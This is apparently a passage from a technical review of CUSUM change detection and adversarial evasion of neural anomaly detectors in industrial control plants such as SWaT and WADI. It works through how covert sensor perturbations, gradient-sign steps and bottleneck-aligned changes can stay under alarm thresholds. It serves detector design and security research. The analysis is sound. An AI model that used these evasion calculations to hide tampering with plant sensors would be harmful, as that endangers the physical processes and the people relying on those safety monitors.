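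| Shift, in noise units | Samples to alarm, Shewhart chart | Samples to alarm, CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Even a shift of 0.25, half the slack, cuts the average time to an alarm from 465 samples to 139. CUSUM loses its advantage only for shifts near 3, which are often detectable from a single reading.

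The slack k matters more as the threshold h rises. If the shift is larger than k, the sum climbs steadily and the delay grows roughly in proportion to h. But if the shift is smaller than k, only an unusual stretch of noise can cause an alarm, and the average wait grows exponentially with h, as does the average time between false alarms. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms therefore delays the detection of large shifts only a little, but delays the detection of small ones a great deal.

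A common refinement starts the sum at h/2 instead of zero after a restart, in case the earlier fault is still present. According to the textbook chapter, this reduces the average delay for a shift of 1 from 10.4 samples to 6.35, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430.

### The limit for a fixed shift

One can prove that no detector does better than CUSUM, given an exact definition of "better". Lorden (1971) supplied one in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes it as the first minimax theory of change detection. Under Lorden's criterion, the best rule is the one with the smallest worst-case expected delay among all rules whose average time between false alarms is at least γ. The worst case covers every time at which the change could begin and every possible history of readings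 before it.

For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero when the change begins, because a positive sum is already closer to the alarm threshold. The worst-case delay is therefore the average time to an alarm starting from zero.

Lorden proved that CUSUM becomes optimal by this criterion as γ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that it is exactly optimal, and not only in the limit. For a fixed change and a large γ, the smallest possible delay is approximately

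log γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

The detection delay is about log γ / D(f₁‖f₀) samples, because the sum has to climb to about log γ and rises by an average of D(f₁‖f₀) per sample. For γ = 100,000 and a shift of 1, the delay is 11.5/0.5, or 23 samples. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 4.6 samples to the delay.

The criterion covers every possible rule, so the limit also applies to a threshold on a neural network's reconstruction error, as long as the network uses the same readings and meets the same false-alarm constraint. A more elaborate detector can use additional readings or a better model of normal behaviour, but it is still limited by the evidence in its readings.

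The result assumes that samples are independent, that the detector knows the distributions before and after the change, and that the change is permanent, but real residuals can violate all three assumptions.

Correlation over time in the noise slows CUSUM, as it slowed the sum of squares. When consecutive noise values have a correlation of 0.9, detecting a constant shift takes about 19 times as long as with independent noise, even if the detector models the correlation correctly. A detector that ignores the correlation also raises false alarms more often than the threshold was chosen to allow.

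A detector's designer rarely knows the altered distribution. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* replaces each unknown distribution with the least favourable member of a class of candidates, and the resulting test is generally slower than one built on the true distributions. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) instead approximates the log-likelihood ratio. It doesn't claim that its stopping rules are optimal, but it calculates a bound on the extra delay. It also reviews detectors that estimate the altered distribution from the incoming data.

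A temporary change may end before CUSUM reaches the threshold. In the worked run, a shift of 1.5 that lasts three samples adds about 3 to the sum, which is below the threshold of 4. Once the shift ends, the sum falls by about 0.5 per sample until it returns to zero.

### When the change shrinks as false alarms become rarer

The classical delay formula assumes that the change stays fixed as γ, the mean time to a false alarm, grows. But an attacker who knows γ can choose a smaller change when γ is larger. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses this kind of attacker, and calls the attacker covert if the smallest achievable detection delay grows in proportion to γ. The time needed to detect the attack is then of the same order of magnitude as the time to a false alarm with no attack.

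Their analysis rests on two formulas for a CUSUM that uses the correct log-likelihood ratio:

average time between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / D(f₀‖f₁)

detection delay ≈ (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / D(f₁‖f₀)

Statisticians had long used both as approximations that neglect overshoot. Ramtin and colleagues prove that they become exact as the altered distribution approaches the normal one, provided that the overshoot vanishes. This is plausible because each sample then moves the sum very little, so the sum can't jump far past the threshold. They check the condition separately for Gaussian and exponential readings.

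The derivation starts from a single run of the SPRT. By Wald's identity, the expected final value of the sum equals the expected number of samples multiplied by the average evidence per sample. If the sum does not overshoot, it ends exactly at one of the two limits, so the error probabilities determine its average final value and hence the average length of the run. Dividing this average length by the probability that a run reaches the upper limit, and letting the lower limit approach zero, gives the CUSUM formulas.

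Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) had already studied a continuous-time version in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, where the noise is Brownian motion and an attack adds a constant drift μ. The sum has no jumps, so it never overshoots the threshold, and both formulas are exact at every γ, with D = μ²/2.

When the threshold h is large, eʰ dominates the first formula and h dominates the second, so the time between false alarms is exponentially longer than the delay. When h is close to zero, both numerators are approximately h²/2. If the two divergences are also equal, as they are for a Gaussian mean shift, an alarm takes almost as long under attack as on normal data.

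The operator chooses the threshold to achieve the required γ, which means solving eʰ − h − 1 = γD(f₀‖f₁). The outcome therefore depends on γD, roughly the amount of evidence that the change would supply over one average interval between false alarms. Ramtin and colleagues find three regimes, shown here for the case where the two divergences become equal:

| What happens to γD as γ grows | Smallest possible delay | Is the attacker covert? |
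|---|---|---|
| It grows without limit | log(γD)/D | No |
| It settles at a constant y | A fixed fraction of γ, between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| It shrinks to zero | Approximately γ | Yes |

In the middle regime, the fraction is (e⁻ʰ + h − 1)/y, where h solves eʰ − h − 1 = y. This fraction is close to 1 when y is small and falls towards zero as y grows.

For Gaussian readings with a small mean shift μ, the divergence is μ²/2, so the attacker is covert when μ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√γ. With a shift of 1/√γ, the delay is about 56% of γ. This shift is 0.01 standard deviations of the noise at γ = 10,000 and 0.001 at γ = 1,000,000. For exponentially distributed readings, the same rule applies to the relative change in their rate.

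The delay approaches its limits gradually as γ grows. Ramtin and colleagues calculated the continuous-time delay for a shift of γ^(−0.75), which is in the third regime. The gap between the delay and γ was 22% of the delay when γ = 100 and still 3.8% when γ = 100,000.

An attacker may also add variance instead of shifting the mean. If the added variance is v, the divergence is approximately v²/4, so v also has to be of order 1/√γ to stay hidden. This case matters for adversarial perturbations whose signs change with the input. A perturbation of ±0.1 noise units with independent random signs adds a variance of 0.01. The best detector with γ = 100,000 needs about 33,000 samples to find it, by the two formulas, compared with about 1,050 for a constant shift of 0.1.

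### Four shifts at the same false-alarm rate

The table gives the detection delay for four constant mean shifts at γ = 100,000, which allows one false alarm about every 28 hours if a sensor delivers a reading every second. The matched CUSUM has its slack k set to half the actual shift, while the fixed one always uses k = 0.5. Both thresholds are set to give the same γ, and the delays are calculated for a single upward sum with independent Gaussian noise.

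| Shift, in noise units | Classical formula, log γ/D | Delay, matched CUSUM | Delay, CUSUM with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 2,300 | 1,050 | 18,000 |
| 0.01 | 230,000 | 24,000 | 84,000 |
| 0.001 | 23,000,000 | 82,000 | 98,000 |

The first row is rough because the formulas leave out overshoot, which is large when each sample can move the sum a long way. In the third row, the classical formula gives a delay longer than the average time between false alarms. This is impossible because a CUSUM that starts from zero will raise an alarm by chance within 100,000 samples on average even if nothing has changed, and an upward shift can only make that alarm come sooner.

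The matched delays are 20 seconds, 17 minutes, just under seven hours and almost 23 hours. The third case is near the covert regime and the fourth is inside it. With a shift of 0.001, an alarm arrives only 18% sooner on average than it would without an attack, so the operator can learn almost nothing from it about whether an attack is happening.

For a shift of 0.1, the fixed CUSUM's default slack makes its delay 17 times longer than that of the CUSUM matched to the shift. An operator can avoid most of this extra delay by running several CUSUMs in parallel. Four CUSUMs, each matched to one row of the table and allowed one false alarm per 400,000 samples, would together keep the average time between false alarms at about 100,000 samples. The delay for a shift of 0.1 would then be about 1,300 samples.

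Parallel tests don't help if the operator is uncertain about the normal mean. A mean estimated from n independent normal samples has a standard error of 1/√n noise units, so a covert shift of 1/√γ is as large as the error left after averaging γ normal samples. For γ = 100,000, both are about 0.003. Any slow drift in a sensor or error in a prediction model, including a learned one, is likely to be larger, and CUSUM will treat it as a change.

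### How much a hidden shift can achieve

A smaller shift stays hidden longer but does less damage per sample. Ramtin and colleagues calculate the total damage by multiplying the detection delay by a damage function, the KL divergence D raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1. They prove that total damage grows fastest, on the order of γ^(1−ρ), when γD stays roughly constant, which is the boundary between detectable and covert changes.

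For a Gaussian mean shift and ρ = 1/2, the damage is proportional to the shift multiplied by the delay. The maximum damage is of order √γ, and the attacker reaches it with a shift of order 1/√γ. For the four matched delays in the table, the accumulated shift is 20, 105, 243 and 82. At γ = 100,000, the formulas give a maximum very close to the third value, with a shift of about 0.0104.

Suppose a flow meter takes one reading a second and its noise has a standard deviation of one litre a minute. An accumulated shift of 243 then corresponds to about four litres over nearly seven hours. The SWaT plant filters that much water in about 13 seconds. Over the same seven hours, noise alone would produce an accumulated error with a standard deviation of 156, so the best constant attack adds less than twice the error that noise typically produces.

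An attacker can accumulate a larger shift when the detector's slack is poorly matched to the shift. With k fixed at 0.5 and γ still at 100,000, the accumulated shift can reach about 2,100 (35 litres in the flow example), at a shift of 0.06. Much of the danger from small constant shifts on one sensor therefore comes from poorly matched detectors, since the theoretical limit on the accumulated shift is much lower.

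The theorem's conclusion about damage depends on the chosen damage function and on the condition that ρ is below 1, so it doesn't show that shifts this small do harm. Engineers often measure control performance by squared error, which corresponds to ρ = 1. Multiplying the square of each shift by its delay gives about 20, 10, 2.4 and 0.08 for the four rows, so by this measure the largest shift does the most damage, even though it is detected fastest. If harm begins only when an error exceeds a safety margin, a shift of 0.01 noise units may do none. A shift can have physical effects on some plants without raising an alarm, but showing this requires models of both the plant and the detector.

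Pooling sensors can shorten the delay without contradicting the theorem, because KL divergences add up when the sensors' noise is independent. If an attack shifts each of 100 sensors by 0.01 in known directions, a detector that combines them gets as much evidence per sample as from one sensor shifted by 0.1. At γ = 100,000, this cuts the delay from about 24,000 samples with one sensor to about 1,050 with all 100.

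In the earlier example, with shifts of 0.3 on each of 100 sensors, a CUSUM given the signs of the shifts would need only about three samples to detect them. If the signs changed at random and the CUSUM could test only for added variance, it would need about 45. This is about twice the 22 samples in the earlier calculation, mostly because the CUSUM has to keep false alarms 100,000 samples apart.

Pooling sensors can reduce the shift an attacker can hide on each one, but covert attacks remain possible. Ramtin and colleagues note that their general results also hold for vectors of readings. The attacker's limit then applies to the combined divergence of all the sensors. An attacker who shifts 100 independent sensors equally would have to make each shift ten times smaller to stay as well hidden as on a single sensor.

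## CUSUM on the residuals of a learned predictor

The delays calculated so far assume that the operator knows how the residuals are distributed in normal operation. In a plant such as SWaT, a model first has to predict each reading, and researchers often train a neural network to do this from earlier readings. An attacker who alters a reading therefore changes both the value the detector checks and the predictions that follow.

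### Two running sums for every sensor

*Anomaly Detection in Cyber Physical Systems Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known design. It trains a long short-term memory (LSTM) network on normal data to predict the next reading. An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes readings in order and carries an internal summary from one step to the next. CUSUM then adds up the prediction errors separately for each sensor, so an alarm also identifies the sensor that triggered it. On the first of the six stages in the SWaT dataset, the detector caught nine of ten attacks with four false alarms.

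Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, rebuilt this detector for all six stages of SWaT and for WADI. Each sensor has a two-sided CUSUM, except that the lower sum runs below zero and so has a negative limit.

Jia and colleagues set the slack c to 0.05 times the standard deviation of the sensor data over the whole recording. The usual slack, k = 0.5, is measured in standard deviations of the residuals. The two are equal when the residuals' standard deviation is a tenth of the data's. If the predictor is ten times more accurate than that, c equals five standard deviations of the residuals, and smaller shifts will rarely accumulate.

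Separate sums for each sensor make an alarm easy to interpret, but they lose the benefit of pooling, which cut the detection delay from about 24,000 samples to 1,050 in the earlier example with 100 sensors. Twenty-five sensors also need 50 sums, which creates more chances for false alarms, so each sum needs a higher threshold to keep the same average time between false alarms across the plant.

### The altered reading enters the residual twice

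A very simple predictor shows what happens when its inputs have been altered. Suppose it expects a sensor's next deviation from its mean to be a times the last one. If an attacker adds δ(t) to each reading, the residual changes by

δ(t) − a·δ(t − 1)

With a = 0.9, a constant offset of 2 noise units raises the first residual by 2 but every later one by only 0.2. Each later prediction is based on a reading that already contains the offset, so the prediction rises by 1.8 and cancels most of it. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 needs about four samples to detect a residual shift of 2 and about 190 to detect a shift of 0.2. The same cancellation explains why a constant shift takes 19 times as long to detect when consecutive noise values have a correlation of 0.9.

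For a small change, a neural network behaves in roughly the same way, but with many more terms:

change in residual ≈ δ(t) − Σₛ Gₛ·δ(t − s)

Here Gₛ holds the gradients of the prediction with respect to the readings s steps earlier, on every channel. The attacker looks for changes whose total effect cancels the existing residual to conceal an anomaly, or pushes the prediction and the measured value apart to cause a false alarm. The SWaT predictor of Jia and colleagues uses the previous 12 seconds of readings, so each altered reading is compared with one prediction and then used as input to the next 12.

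An attacker can conceal an anomaly without altering the sensor readings that the detector compares with its predictions. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*, built a similar detector for the first stage of SWaT, which predicted one flow reading and one level reading and whose inputs included the states of valves and pumps. They then solved for valve and pump inputs that minimised the difference between predicted and real sensor values during a recorded attack that overfills a tank. The summed residuals of both sensors stayed below the alarm limits until the alteration ended, when the inputs jumped back to their real values and caused a large spike in the prediction error.

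The result covers a single attack and assumes that the attacker knows the detector and the plant perfectly. It shows that such an attacker can conceal an attack through the prediction alone, but not how often this would succeed.

The moving comparison also makes the gradient unreliable, as it did for the SWaT flow sensor described earlier. When Zizzo and colleagues altered two flow sensors together in the same 2020 experiments, gradient-sign steps raised the detection loss unless the steps were very small. A failed gradient-sign step is therefore weak evidence that a predictor-based detector is robust.

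A fuller optimisation minimises the detector's output over the entire attack while altering as few sensors as possible. It hid 23 of the 24 attacks that the detector had caught when monitoring only continuous sensors, and 27 of 29 when the detector also monitored actuators. The three failures came from sensor noise that the attacker could not predict. In one case, altering a single tank-level reading lowered the residuals on all four sensors that had raised alarms. The optimisation makes the large, visible changes to a few sensors described earlier, so these results show how far an attacker can steer the prediction, but not what a small perturbation can do.

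Whether the altered data hid an attack depended partly on the particular network. When Zizzo and colleagues trained a new detector with the same design and data, it missed 18 of the 23 hidden attacks in the continuous case and 15 of the 27 in the mixed case.

Both detectors modify Page's CUSUM. They subtract one standard deviation from each residual, set negative results to zero and sum the results over a sliding window, which covered 100 samples in 2019 and 10 in 2020. The 10-sample window spans at most ten seconds, so if a shift is too small to reach the limit in that time, a longer shift only makes it more likely that noise will push the sum over the limit. A true CUSUM would keep accumulating any shift larger than its slack.

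### What 1% noise did to the detector

Jia and colleagues tested much smaller sensor changes. They sought perturbations that would raise the prediction error above the alarm threshold on normal data and lower it below the threshold on attack data. They approximated these perturbations with a single gradient-sign step, taken along the gradient for normal data and against it for attack data.

The step for sensors, each scaled from 0 to 1, was 0.01 or 0.1. Two of the four settings also altered actuators, by 0.5 for valves and 1 for pumps. A pump can therefore switch between off and on even in the setting labelled "all channels, 1%".

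| Data and altered channels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, none | 89.40% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 5% |
| SWaT, sensors, 1% | 52.38% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 50% |
| SWaT, sensors, 10% | 48.78% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 70% |
| SWaT, all channels, 1% | 51.85% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 45% |
| SWaT, all channels, 10% | 28.84% | 0.12 | 0.84 | 80% |
| WADI, none | 71.36% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 30% |
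| WADI, sensors, 1% | 52.85% | 0.43 | 0.65 | 55% |
| WADI, sensors, 10% | 49.88% | 0.42 | 0.67 | 60% |
| WADI, all channels, 1% | 33.28% | 0.34 | 0.96 | 100% |
| WADI, all channels, 10% | 32.23% | 0.33 | 0.95 | 100% |

The last column is calculated from the other three, which determine how many records of each kind the detector misclassified. Its values are rounded to the nearest five percentage points because the published precision and recall have only two decimal places.

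One per cent noise on SWaT's sensors hid more of the attack data, cutting recall from 0.86 to 0.53. It also raised the false positive rate from about 5% to about 50%. The detector then raised alarms on roughly half of the attack data and half of the normal data, so an alarm gave almost no information about whether an attack was under way. Accuracy fell by 37 percentage points, with about 20 due to missed detections and 17 to false alarms.

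On WADI, the same noise lowered recall only from 0.70 to 0.65. Accuracy fell by 18.5 points, but about 17 of those came from false alarms, so the experiment shows very little concealment of attacks there. When the perturbation included WADI's actuators, the detector raised an alarm on nearly every record.

The lowest accuracy on SWaT, 28.84%, came mostly from false alarms. Precision had fallen to 0.12 while recall was still 0.84, so the detector was raising alarms almost all the time, but the perturbation had not made the attacks look normal. This is still a serious failure, because an operator would soon stop trusting such a detector.

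A real attacker would probably pursue one of these aims at a time. Someone hiding an attack has no reason to alter normal data and draw attention with false alarms. The relevant result for that attacker is the fall in recall, since the fall in accuracy exaggerates the effect.

A 1% change has a large effect because the prediction depends on about 300 sensor values, 25 or so for each of 12 seconds, and the gradient-sign step moves all of them in the directions that change the prediction most. The effects add up, as they did in the example with 100 sensors. If a sensor's readings spread evenly over its range, their standard deviation is 0.29 on the normalised scale and the slack is about 0.014, so a change of 0.01 in the compared reading would not accumulate on its own.

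Each reading belongs to several windows, so a perturbation computed separately for each window may change the same reading in different ways and not correspond to any single stream of readings. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026) defines concealment and induced false alarms as one optimisation problem with constraints that prevent this. A reading must receive the same change in every window that contains it, stay within its physical range and not jump abruptly relative to its neighbours. The optimisation problems in the 2021 experiment limit only the size of the change.

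### Labels and thresholds in the 2021 experiment

Recall is computed over different sets of attack records before and after the perturbation, because Jia and colleagues recomputed the true labels after adding noise. They did this because enough noise can push a reading past the limits that define an attack. For these limits, they used the operators' acceptable range for each sensor in SWaT, and the range seen in normal operation plus a small tolerance in WADI.

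The published precision, recall and accuracy on the unaltered SWaT data are consistent with each other only if about 60% of the records counted as attacks, but only 12.14% are labelled as attacks in the dataset. With 10% noise on all channels, the implied share of attacks is about 11%. The recall values of 0.86 and 0.84 therefore come from very different sets of records. Comparing the unaltered data with the 1% sensor noise case is safer because the implied share stays near 60%.

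The choice of thresholds also favoured the original detector. For each sensor, Jia and colleagues compared the CUSUM values with the attack labels and set the threshold at the lowest peak that marked an attack. For the tank-level sensor LIT101 this gave thresholds of 50 and −2, so errors in one direction had to accumulate 25 times as far as errors in the other before raising an alarm. An operator who has never recorded an attack could not choose thresholds this way, so the starting accuracy of 89.40% is probably optimistic. The experiment also does not show what would happen at a fixed false-positive rate.

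### Simple rules caught most of the altered data

SWaT also has 23 rules that relate its sensors and actuators. One requires the first tank's inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds of the level falling to 500 mm. Jia and colleagues found that these rules flagged 88.12% of the altered data. With the rules in place, accuracy returned to 86.11%, close to its original value. The rules gave substantially less protection after a further search for altered data that also satisfied them.

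The 88.12% comes from the setting with 10% noise on all channels, in which the perturbation also switches valves and pumps. Gradient signs are computed without regard to what a pump should be doing at a given water level, so they readily produce forbidden combinations. One rule, linking a chemical sensor to two pumps, accounted for 71.28% of the detections, and seven rules detected nothing. Jia and colleagues observe that the rules depend mainly on actuator states and that minor changes to sensor values do not affect them. The result is good evidence that the rules catch clumsy changes to actuators, but little evidence that they would catch 1% noise on sensors alone, which cut recall to 0.53. WADI had no rule checks to test.

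### Signals that are too easy to predict

A detector can also fail because an implausible signal is easy to predict. In *No Need to Know Physics* (2020), Erba and Tippenhauer tested an older kind of predictor, an autoregressive model that forecasts a sensor's next value as a weighted sum of its last 20. They applied CUSUM to the residuals for one BATADAL pressure sensor, the one that revealed the most attacks by itself. They then replaced the sensor's readings during the attacks with artificial signals.

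| Readings during the attacks | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack data | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Constant value | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Earlier normal readings | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Random noise, half the normal spread | 0.005 | 0.11 |
| Random noise, 0.8 of the normal spread | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Random noise, 0.9 of the normal spread | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Random noise, full normal spread | 0.31 | 0.88 |

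A constant pressure reading eliminated every correct alarm, even though it is physically implausible. The constant was the sensor's average value, which the model predicts almost exactly, so the residuals shrink towards zero. The slack then pulls both sums back to zero and holds them there. This form of CUSUM only detects residuals that have moved away from their normal mean, so it misses residuals that are abnormally small.

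Real pressure readings are similar to the ones just before them, so the model predicts that each new value will be fairly close to the last few. Independent random noise breaks this pattern and produces larger residuals if the noise is large enough.

A model that predicts each reading from the previous one, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, gives a similar pattern. Its residuals are 1.29 times their normal size when the noise has the sensor's full spread, and 1.03 times when the noise has 0.8 of that spread. In the BATADAL test, recall was slightly higher with full-spread noise than on the original attack data.

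These replacements are not small perturbations, and a person looking at the trace would notice a flat line immediately. They matter because they expose the assumption behind all residual tests that abnormal readings are harder to predict than normal ones. The original detector was also weak, with a recall of 0.28 before anyone altered the data.

### Newer tests without attack labels

Thresholds set on normal data are closer to what an operator could use, but on SWaT they can transfer badly from one week to the next. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, examined residuals from five detectors without CUSUM. They set each threshold at the value that 1% of normal training scores exceeded. On the later test data, four of the detectors flagged between 78.3% and 80.3% of normal readings. The fifth, which derives models of the process automatically from normal operation,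 flagged 1.3%.

Changes in normal behaviour between the two periods caused this. CUSUM would be at least as vulnerable to them, because a persistent change larger than the slack accumulates until it triggers an alarm. A moving threshold based on recent scores helped in some cases, cutting the false positive rate of one of the four detectors to 3.3% with a recall of 71.1%. This difficulty does not show up when thresholds are chosen from attack labels, as in the 2021 experiment.

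Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Digital Twin Degradation*, combined an LSTM predictor with CUSUM and used no attack data in training or calibration. Their network predicts readings up to ten steps ahead. A statistical model trained on normal data converts the size and trend of the prediction errors into one anomaly score for the whole plant, and a two-sided CUSUM accumulates the standardised score. They count an attack as detected if at least one alarm occurs during it.

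On this measure, the detector caught all 35 attacks in SWaT, 48 of 50 in HAI (a dataset from another industrial testbed), and 2 of 5 in BATADAL. The average delays were about 22, 28 and 10 samples, and false alarms began on 1.38%, 0.48% and 0.50% of normal samples, respectively.

Those false-alarm rates look low because they count only the start of each alarm. The detector holds an alarm for 10 samples and then cannot start another for 50, so it can start at most one every 60 samples, a maximum rate of 1.67%. On SWaT, it raises a false alarm about every 72 samples, which is close to that maximum. At one sample a second, an attack lasting several minutes would probably overlap with a false alarm by chance.

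This is unsurprising given that Kampourakis and colleagues used a slack of 0.05 and a threshold of 3. With those values, a two-sided CUSUM on independent Gaussian scores would raise a false alarm after about ten samples on average. Adding the 60 samples of holding and waiting gives a false alarm roughly every 70 samples, close to the rate on SWaT.

They also delayed the predictor's inputs by ten samples to imitate a slow network. The detector then caught four BATADAL attacks instead of two, but its false-alarm rate also rose from 0.50% to 1.67%, the most it allows. More frequent alarms are a simpler explanation for the extra detections than their suggestion that the delay made the attacks more visible. The result on undelayed HAI data is more convincing, with one false alarm about every 200 samples.

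Kampourakis and colleagues tested only recorded attacks, not perturbations computed from gradients. Ghosh and colleagues tested gradient-based perturbations on 14 detectors in 2026, but none of those detectors combines a predictor with CUSUM. Neither study therefore shows whether 1% noise would still halve the accuracy of a predictor-based CUSUM with thresholds set from normal data.

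## Autoencoder reconstruction error under small perturbations

When an attacker alters a reading, the change affects a predictor's later predictions, but it affects an autoencoder's output immediately because the network reconstructs each reading from a set that includes the altered one. The reconstruction therefore reproduces part of the change, and the residual contains only the rest.

### Encoder, bottleneck and error score

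An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns n readings into d numbers, and a decoder, which turns those d numbers back into n values. The layer that holds the d numbers is called the bottleneck. If d is smaller than n, the network can't just copy its input, so it has to rely on regularities in the data, such as the link between the flow into a tank and the rise in its level.

*Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) compared several designs on plant data, including the variational autoencoder, which forces the bottleneck values to follow a chosen distribution. A plain autoencoder whose bottleneck was half the size of its input gave the best results.

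Training minimizes the squared difference between the network's input and output on normal data, so engineers need no examples of attacks. The method assumes that the network will then reconstruct unfamiliar readings poorly. *Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) gives sudden spikes, missing values and unusual trends as examples of inputs that should produce a large error.

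Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested a typical autoencoder detector. The detector averages the squared residuals over all sensors and sets the alarm threshold τ at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on training data. To reduce false alarms, it averages the error over a short window and compares that average with the same τ. With a 60-second window on the WADI dataset, it had a recall of 0.68 and a false positive rate of 1%.

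### Changes that the bottleneck reproduces

The linear case shows exactly which changes raise the error. PCA works like an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder, and it is a reasonable model for plant data. In Kravchik and Shabtai's tests on SWaT, PCA applied to short windows scored an F1 of 0.879, against 0.844 for the autoencoder. They think PCA did better because many relations between SWaT's sensors are linear. On WADI, the autoencoder scored higher, with 0.750 against 0.683 for PCA.

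Let the columns of a matrix V be the d retained components, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to one another. For readings x, measured from their normal mean, the reconstruction and the residual are

x̂ = VVᵀx and r = x − VVᵀx

Any change δ splits into a part inside the space of the retained components, δ_in, and a part at right angles to it, δ_out. PCA reproduces δ_in completely, so the residual becomes r + δ_out and the squared error becomes

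‖r‖² + 2r·δ_out + ‖δ_out‖²

Suppose two gauges measure the level of the same tank, so their normal readings rise and fall together. A single component with equal weight on both gauges describes these readings. Raising both readings by 2 units leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. Raising only the first by 2 units is the same as raising both by 1, then moving the first up by 1 and the second down by 1. If the reconstruction error was zero before, the squared error is now 2, although the squared length of the change is 4.

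δ_in can be arbitrarily large without adding to the error. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove this by starting from a normal sample's reconstruction and adding any combination of the retained components. PCA reproduces the result perfectly, however far it lies from all the normal data. The proof also covers linear autoencoders, because a fully trained one reproduces the same space as PCA.

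Bouman and Heskes found the same failure in small nonlinear networks. Some networks reconstructed points far outside the training data almost perfectly, and some did so for points between two separate clusters of training data. In a plant with two operating modes, a mixture of readings from both might therefore pass as normal even though the plant never produces it. Bouman and Heskes mention detectors that also check the bottleneck values, but their experiments suggest this doesn't always help, since an anomaly can have nearly normal values there.

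### A hundred sensors and ten components

Suppose a PCA detector retains ten components of the data from the 100 sensors in the earlier example, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The detector reproduces the noise in those ten directions, so the reconstruction error is the noise in the other 90. On normal data the squared error has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of √180 ≈ 13.4. An alarm threshold of 130 is about three standard deviations above the mean, and roughly 0.4% of normal samples exceed it.

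A perturbation of 0.3 on every sensor has a squared length of 9. If the perturbation is unrelated to the noise, the middle term of the formula averages to zero, so the mean error rises to at most 99. Only about 2.4% of the altered samples would raise an alarm.

An attacker who knows the components can avoid even this small rise in error. In the earlier example, a downstream model adds up the readings with weights of +1 or −1, and changes of 0.3 raise its output by 30. If the weights have no special relation to the ten components, about a tenth of their squared length lies inside the retained space. The attacker can then raise the output by the same amount with a change that lies entirely inside that space. This change is larger, with a Euclidean length of 9.5, or nearly one noise unit per sensor, but the mean error stays at 90. Collecting more samples wouldn't help, because the change doesn't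 affect the reconstruction error.

Averaging over time helps against the simpler perturbation of 0.3 if the operator recalculates the threshold. Averaging 60 independent samples reduces the standard deviation of the error from 13.4 to 1.7. A threshold of about 95 would then give the same false-alarm rate as before and flag nearly every altered window. If the threshold stays at 130, as in the rule that Erba and colleagues tested, a window with a mean error of 99 would almost never exceed it, so averaging would make the detector less sensitive to small persistent changes.

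*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) compares detectors that protect a forecasting model. Attacks added 0.35 units of forecasting error per unit of perturbation when an autoencoder with two bottleneck values monitored the inputs, and 0.45 when a simpler norm-based detector did. The autoencoder therefore limited the attacker to less effective perturbation directions. These ratios don't account for how large a perturbation each detector lets through, which also affects the total damage.

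### How far a small change can move the error

For a nonlinear autoencoder A, the residual is r = x − A(x). Let J be the matrix of derivatives of A, which shows how much each rebuilt value changes when each reading changes. For a small δ, the new residual is approximately r + (I − J)δ, where I is the identity matrix. To first order, the squared error is therefore

‖x + δ − A(x + δ)‖² ≈ ‖r‖² + 2rᵀ(I − J)δ

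The next term is approximately ‖(I − J)δ‖², where J is VVᵀ in the linear case. If J is close to I, the network reproduces small changes almost completely, and the error stays nearly the same. If some entries of J are large, the network amplifies changes in some inputs, and ordinary noise can produce large errors.

*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) states that networks with many parameters may reproduce subtle manipulations with little error, and that USAD, an autoencoder-based detector, can perform poorly on attacks that stay within two standard deviations of normal data. *ARTA* states that detectors relying only on reconstruction error are sensitive to noise and often fail to distinguish subtle anomalies.

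The expansion is an approximation, but a bound on the network's sensitivity gives an exact guarantee. Let L be the most that the unsquared error ‖r‖ can change per unit length of δ, anywhere the perturbation could take the readings. The error after the change is then at most ‖r‖ + L‖δ‖. With a threshold τ on the squared error, the change can't cause an alarm if

‖δ‖ < (√τ − ‖r‖) / L

For PCA, L is 1. In the 100-sensor example, √130 − √90 is about 1.9, so no change shorter than 1.9 can raise an alarm on a sample with the average error of 90. This allows a change of 0.19 on every sensor, with any combination of signs. The guarantee prevents false alarms from very small perturbations, but an attacker targeting another model can also use it to calculate how large a change will pass.

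A change of 0.3 on every sensor has a length of 3, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If the signs of the individual changes are unrelated to the noise, they rarely raise an alarm, as calculated above. An attacker who wants a false alarm would instead give each sensor's change the same sign as its residual. This raises the typical error from 90 to about 144, well over the threshold.

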